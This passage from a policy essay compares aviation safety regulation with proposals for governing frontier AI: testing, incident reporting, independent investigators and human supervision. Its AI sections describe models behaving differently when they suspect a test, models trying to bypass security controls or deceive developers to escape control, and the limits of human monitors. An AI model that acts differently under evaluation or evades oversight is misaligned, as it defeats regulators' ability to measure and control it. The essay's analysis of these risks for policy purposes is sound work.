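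| 2014 | The FAA plans a proposal by 2018 and a final rule in 2022 |
| 2018 | Congress repeals its order before the FAA has issued any rule |
| 2021 | After two sightseeing aircraft collide in Alaska, the NTSB asks for ADS-B In on air-tour, commuter and charter aircraft |
| June 2023 | The FAA refuses, saying that its current requirements are adequate |
| 6 November 2024 | The FAA refuses again |
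| 29 January 2025 | An airliner and an Army helicopter collide near Washington |

The Air Current reported that the FAA had at first agreed that such equipment helps, but preferred to encourage airlines to install it voluntarily because a rule could "take several years". The voluntary approach left both aircraft in the Washington collision without a full installation.

The recommendation refused in November 2024 concerned air-tour operators, so accepting it would not have put a display in the airliner or the helicopter. Congress's 2018 repeal of the original order probably mattered more, because that order could have covered an airport as congested as Reagan National. Even without the repeal, a final rule in 2022 might have given airlines several years to comply.

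The FAA could also have counted many deaths from before 2025. Homendy said that since 2008 the NTSB had investigated 211 collisions and losses of separation in the air, which killed 281 people, only 67 of them near Washington. At the current value of a statistical life, 281 deaths over 18 years come to about $220 million a year. ADS-B In would not have prevented every collision, so this is an upper limit on the value of the lives it could have saved.

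PBS's *Bill on NTSB-recommended aircraft locator systems fails in the House* reported that the cost is less certain. Homendy said that the owner of a small aircraft can use a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines has equipped more than 300 Airbus A321s. The pilots' union wants displays and alerts built into the cockpit instead of portable devices. Built-in systems would cost more but be harder to miss.

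After the collision, Congress took up two rival bills. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The House voted 264 to 133 for it in February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the fast-track procedure (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). House committee leaders had introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, days earlier. The NTSB (2026) refused to support that version, and noted in its comparison of the two bills that the House version required many aircraft only to be "capable" of receiving the signals. The House then strengthened the ALERT Act and passed it 396 to 10 in April, with the same 2031 deadline as the ROTOR Act (DLA Piper, *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act*, 2026).

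Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that leaders from both chambers agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 that civil aircraft required to have ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In. They had not agreed on military aircraft, which is a serious gap because the Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out on the night of the collision, according to Funk (2026) in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. Ground stations can relay the radar positions of aircraft that are not broadcasting, but a direct broadcast is better.

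The agreement had not become law by late November. Daleo (2026), in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, reported that Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, would not be surprised if it was delayed until 2027. If the current Congress ends in early January without passing a bill, the sponsors will have to introduce a new one. The FAA said in May that it would start work on its own rule, but it said legislation could determine the timing.

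### Ranking measures by the risk they remove

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) tries to act earlier and without waiting for rules. The FAA and the industry set it up in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Its members, which include airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, carry out most of its measures voluntarily.

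CAST's analysts break accidents down into sequences of events and ask experts which measures would have interrupted them. In simplified form, they estimate:

risk removed = share of fatality risk × chance that the measure works × share of the fleet that adopts it

Suppose crashes into terrain account for 30 percent of the risk of death, a better warning system would prevent 80 percent of them, and 90 percent of aircraft will have it. The system would remove 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22 percent, of the total risk. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) then compares this reduction with the system's cost and with what other measures would achieve. It also has to avoid counting an accident twice when two measures, such as the warning system and better approach procedures, would each prevent it.

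This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since it directs money to the largest risks rather than the latest crash. But it depends heavily on experts' guesses about what would have worked, and much of the evidence still comes from accidents. CAST now also uses the pooled data in ASIAS. That data included pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters near Washington, but the collision there still happened.

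CAST says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The fall was real, but there are reasons not to credit CAST with all of it. Arnold Barnett found that the risk worldwide fell to about a sixth of its earlier level between 1988–97 and 2008–17, and at that pace it would drop by about 59 percent in ten years. The FAA also required some of CAST's most important measures, such as improved terrain warnings.

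The 83 percent fall also depends on the choice of years. The ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes killed 340 people in 1996, so any baseline that includes that year is unusually high, and the Colgan crash came just after the period ended. A fall of 83 percent is equivalent to going from six equally deadly accidents to one. If the risk had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in eight. CAST probably sped up the decline, but nobody can say by how much.

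### Locked cockpit doors

Neither CAST's formula nor a cost-benefit analysis works well if a measure creates a danger that nobody included in the calculation. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, the FAA required airlines to fit reinforced, locked cockpit doors by April 2003. The designers let a crew member outside open the door with a code in case both pilots collapsed, but they also let a pilot inside block the code in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it.

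In March 2015, the first officer of a Germanwings flight waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps. There had been a warning 16 months earlier, when a Mozambican captain locked out his first officer and crashed the plane, killing 33 people.

The two crashes killed 183 people, but the doors may still have saved lives overall. Nearly 3,000 people died in the September 2001 attacks, so preventing even one attack on that scale would have saved far more people than the crashes killed. Nobody knows whether the doors did prevent one, partly because passengers are now more likely to fight a hijacker.

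Days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, which US airlines already required. If a pilot leaves, a flight attendant goes in. The attendant can open the door for the returning pilot, but may not be able to stop a determined pilot from crashing the plane. Swapping places also keeps the door open longer, which gives a hijacker a better chance to get in. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide after assessing the risk, and Germanwings's parent, Lufthansa, dropped the rule the next year.

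Screening pilots for mental illness has a different weakness, which is false alarms. If one pilot in 100,000 would deliberately crash an aircraft, a test that identified that pilot but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless pilots for each dangerous one. No real test is nearly that good, and grounding so many pilots would give others more reason to hide their symptoms. The Germanwings pilot had seen several doctors in the months before the crash, and one had recommended hospital treatment, but none of them told the airline or the regulator. Europe has since required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to offer confidential support from other pilots. The support programmes are probably more useful, because a pilot's state of mind can change long after the assessment.

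The United States has also tried to protect the cockpit while the door is open. In 2018 Congress gave the FAA a year to require a secondary barrier on new airliners, a light gate outside the cockpit that delays an attacker for a few seconds. The FAA issued the rule in 2023 with a deadline of August 2025, which it later extended by about a year. The rule does not cover aircraft already in service, and the gate cannot stop a pilot who has locked the cockpit door from the inside.

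## Applying aviation's methods to frontier AI

Several proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, copy aviation directly. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Dario Amodei, calls for rules modelled on the FAA's. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would cover. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. The testing could be done by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Using private evaluators would resemble the FAA's use of delegation.

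Other writers would apply aviation's ways of learning from mistakes to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, discusses Chatzipanagiotis's case for keeping AI incident reports separate from liability and having an independent body investigate incidents.

Another proposal, for staged permission, is a little like ETOPS. Amodei suggested in late 2026 that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. The White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. His objection has some merit, because a large company can afford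 audits that might ruin a small one. But a compute threshold would exempt most small companies, and a pause would also delay the leading company.

None of this is US federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

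### Which of aviation's conditions hold

Aviation's methods grew up under conditions that AI shares only in part.

| Condition | In aviation | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions of failure | ICAO defines accidents and serious incidents | Few exist, but governments could write more |
| Countable use | Airlines report flights and flight hours | Companies can count use on their own servers, but not copies that people run themselves |
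| Stable designs | A type certificate fixes the design | A company can freeze a model, but new tools and settings change what it can do |
| Physical evidence | Wreckage and flight recorders | Computer logs, if someone keeps them |
| Shared losses | A crash can put passengers off flying with any airline | A rival may gain customers from a competitor's failure |

Governments could create the first condition fairly quickly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous, and proposes that US agencies publish hazard levels within six months. But any list written in advance will miss some hazards. General-purpose models can cause harm in very different settings, and some abilities appear only after release, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out.

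Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale and deals with it by giving investigators discretion. In July 2013 a fire broke out in a parked, empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow. It was neither an accident nor a serious incident under ICAO's definitions, but Britain's chief inspector used his legal powers to investigate anyway, according to AAIB's *30 years of investigating serious incidents*. A short list of AI events that companies must report, plus an investigator free to look beyond it, would probably work better than trying to list every event.

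A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily count how often it is used, but those counts are weaker evidence of safety than flight hours are. If a model completes 10 million tasks without a serious incident, the method used for aircraft parts would give 95 percent confidence that the true incident rate is below about 1 in 3.3 million, but only if future tasks resemble past ones. Attackers look for requests that get past a model's safeguards, and once they find one they can use it thousands of times. Every copy of the model also has the same flaws, so 10 million tasks are a much narrower test than 10 million flights by different crews in different aircraft.

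Designs are the bigger obstacle. Ansari explains that a model can gain abilities after training if users give it tools, more time to reason or more attempts at a problem. Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by retraining it. DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools that engineers use in certification, offers a partial remedy. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that if a tool's working environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent or qualify the tool again. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule. A company that gave its model access to bank accounts, for example, would then have to show that the earlier tests still applied.

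Withdrawing permission to use a model works only while the company controls it. The FAA could ground the 787 because it knew where the aircraft were and who operated them. No regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so withdrawing permission is the one aviation method that cannot be applied to openly released models.

The last condition is also partly missing. AI companies have some common interest in avoiding a disaster, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. But each company has a reason to keep going until the others stop. A regulator can make their goodwill less important by applying the same rules to all of them, though it cannot make rivals suffer equally from one company's failure.

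In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and argues that learning why a policy would not transfer is itself useful. The same is true of aviation, especially for testing.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model might behave differently when a regulator is watching. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered whether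 it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suspicion does not prove that a model would behave worse in private. But a small calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 sensitive tasks when it suspects nothing, and in 1 in 10,000 when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of test cases, testers will see a rate of:

0.04 × 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0005

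That is a measured rate of 1 in 2,000. If the model suspects nothing in real use, the true rate is 20 times higher. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong rate more precisely, so testers also need evidence from ordinary work. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for legislation. They could see how a model behaves inside the company before its release, although the model might suspect that it is being watched there too.

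Frontier AI also has no agreed pass mark for safety. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation and asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Engineers can apply aviation's one-in-a-billion limit because they can measure how often parts fail, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator could still forbid specific behaviors in testing, such as giving a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, but that would be closer to banning known faults than to proving that a model is safe.

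Companies may also train models to do well on the tests. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which evaluators kept some details of their tests secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction for most tests but widened it for a few. The simulation was simplified and meant to suggest hypotheses. It gives regulators a reason to use secret tests but not to rely on them alone.

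### Five years or seven weeks

EASA gives the manufacturer of a large aircraft five years to complete certification. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. If every release needed a 90-day review and the reviews ran one after another, a company could release about four models a year.

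Aviation regulators usually examine only what has changed since a design was last approved. This is harder with AI because further training can alter a model's behaviour on almost any subject, whereas engineers can at least try to list the parts of an aircraft that a new engine affects. Repeating a short set of tests for the most serious risks in full for each new model seems more realistic than an AI version of aviation's changed product rule.

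Staged permission is more promising in one respect, because AI gathers experience so quickly. The FAA normally wants 250,000 engine hours before it considers 120-minute ETOPS flights. A company running 100,000 copies of a model at once would reach 250,000 hours of operation in two and a half hours. But hours spent answering easy questions would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it has access to a power grid's controls. ETOPS also relies on tracking engine shutdowns, which are common enough to count and similar enough to compare. An AI version would need its own precursor to track, such as how often a model tries to bypass a security control per 1,000 hours of comparable work.

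Requiring permission to use a model for AI research may also be hard to enforce. Lorica thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to evaluate a model before it helps build its successor, but he doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on "recursive self-improvement" without a clear definition. He asks whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. A rule that names particular uses, such as choosing which experiments to run, would be easier to enforce.

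### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation regulators have had to consider AI because manufacturers want to put machine learning into aircraft. A machine learning program learns from examples, so engineers do not write each rule. This conflicts with DO-178C, the software standard that requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. A trained neural network has no line of code that corresponds to "recognise a runway". Zietsman quotes a study for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

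Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, describe three levels of AI in EASA's plans. At Level 1, AI assists a person; at Level 2, people and AI work together; and at Level 3, the AI acts on its own. EASA published its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and a draft that added Level 2 in 2023, and it planned to publish guidance on full autonomy in 2028.

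In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on how companies could show that an AI system is trustworthy. It covers the first two of EASA's AI levels and leaves full autonomy and generative AI, which includes frontier models, for later work.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and does not set rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA intends to start with learned systems in less critical uses and gain experience before going further.

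Industry bodies in Europe and the United States are writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, it replaces tracing code with tracing data and models, and replaces exact behaviour with statistical limits on performance. It also requires developers to describe the conditions in which the system will operate. The first version covers models that finish training before they enter service. Zietsman complains that neither this standard nor EASA's proposal specifies what the written instructions that govern an AI system must contain.

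Aviation regulators are preparing to accept machine learning that is narrow, fixed and confined to known conditions, such as a system that finds a runway in a camera image. A frontier model is none of these, and aviation regulators would not let one control an airliner. "Regulate AI like aircraft" could therefore mean something much stricter than Amodei's proposal.

### Reporting AI incidents

Some governments already require AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Freshfields, a law firm, lists the article's deadlines. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

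| Scheme | Who reports to whom | How soon | Protection | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers and others to NASA | Within 10 days to qualify for a waiver | Confidentiality, and no penalty for many honest mistakes | NASA passes on hazards but does not investigate |
| EU aviation rules | Staff to their employer, which informs the authorities | 72 hours for each step | Employers may not punish honest mistakes | The employer and the authorities |
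| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The company that provides the system to a national authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for the widest harms | No waiver of penalties | The company itself |
| California | AI developers and the public to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports exempt from public-records law; protection for some whistleblowers | No independent investigator |
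| New York | Large AI developers to a state office | 72 hours | No waiver of penalties | No independent investigator |

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties in the EU. They can follow a voluntary code under which they report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The boundary between the two sets of duties is unclear, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* finds the Act contradictory about whether an incident concerns a system or the model inside it. In the Paris Call, signed in November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, The Next Web reported that month.

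The main difference between incident reporting in aviation and AI is that aviation also collects reports from individuals about mistakes that did no harm. The AI reporting deadlines are not unusually slow. The EU's AI reporting rules mostly apply after someone has died, fallen seriously ill or lost an essential service. California comes closer to near-miss reporting, because its definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. But the duty to report falls on the company, and an engineer who notices something odd has no equivalent of NASA, which collects individual reports in aviation.

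*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the AI Act could follow the EU's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reports with protection for the people who make them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds no dedicated, secure system for reporting AI incidents, and says that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from sharing what they know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that in cyber insurance, companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

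The objection to shielding incident reports from liability is that AI companies have not earned that protection. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. As a compromise based on aviation's rules, an AI scheme could protect engineers who report honest mistakes, as ASRS protects pilots, and bar courts from using their reports, while leaving the company liable for any harm that victims can prove with other evidence.

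*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself and that analysis of the causes of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Even a mature system like aviation's can fail to act on reports, as it did before the Washington collision.

### An investigator with no stake

Under the AI Act, a company that reports a serious incident also investigates it. Freshfields notes that before the company tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, much as wreckage is left undisturbed after a plane crash. A stronger law would also require companies to keep logs for a fixed period. Boeing routinely deleted factory video after 30 days, which helped to hide who had opened the door plug.

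AI investigators would have a major advantage over the NTSB because they could rerun an incident thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, if the company had kept the exact model and inputs. They would still struggle to explain the results, because researchers only partly understand why models behave as they do. But they could often identify the conditions that led to the failure, which is enough for a useful recommendation.

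Making the investigator independent may be harder. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours a commission with several members but thinks it unlikely, given recent Supreme Court rulings, that Congress can still protect such a body from the president. PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that officials at the government's AI centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

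Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes using independent standard-setters and auditors to avoid a regulator controlled by the White House. That would remove pressure from the White House, but Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they test also pay them. A levy on all AI companies could pay the auditors instead, and someone other than the company being audited could choose its auditor.

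### What a regulator should keep for itself

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all support independent testing but disagree about the US government's role, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). One option is a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) argues that such a body's success would depend on the details of its design.

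The case for delegation is at least as strong as in aviation, since the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. But the history of the 737 MAX suggests that a regulator should never delegate certain things:

- **The hazard rating.** An AI company should not set its own model's danger level, as Boeing did for MCAS.
- **Assumptions about people.** If a company's safety case depends on staff stopping a model in time, the regulator should see that tested.
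- **Changes after review.** A company should have to report new tools, wider access or further training before they take effect, so that officials do not act on outdated information as they did with MCAS.
- **Unfavourable results.** Evaluators need the raw results, including failed tests like the one Boeing did not share with the FAA, and a direct line to the regulator.

The regulator also needs enough experts of its own to understand what it receives, because without them its power to block a release would be largely a formality.

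### What human supervisors can catch

Many safety plans for AI rely on a person who watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Research on automation gives little support for this when the person has to watch for rare failures over long periods, because attention and skills fade. The problem is worse when the system acts quickly. If an AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a supervisor must approve each one, the supervisor has 3.6 seconds per action, less than the four seconds Boeing assumed pilots would take to respond to an MCAS failure.

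A regulator should require an AI company to prove that its human supervision works. The regulator could plant harmless faults in ordinary work and count how many the supervisors catch. It should not warn them, because engineers who know they are being audited are a poor guide to ordinary performance, just as test pilots are a poor guide to how ordinary pilots fly.

TCAS uses software to monitor and relies on people to act, which suggests a better division of work for AI. Automatic monitors could stop an agent as soon as it tries something outside its permissions, and people could decide whether to let it continue. Supervisors could also approve the few actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money, deleting data or changing who has access to a system. The monitors would need careful tuning, because staff who face hundreds of false alarms a day may start approving everything.
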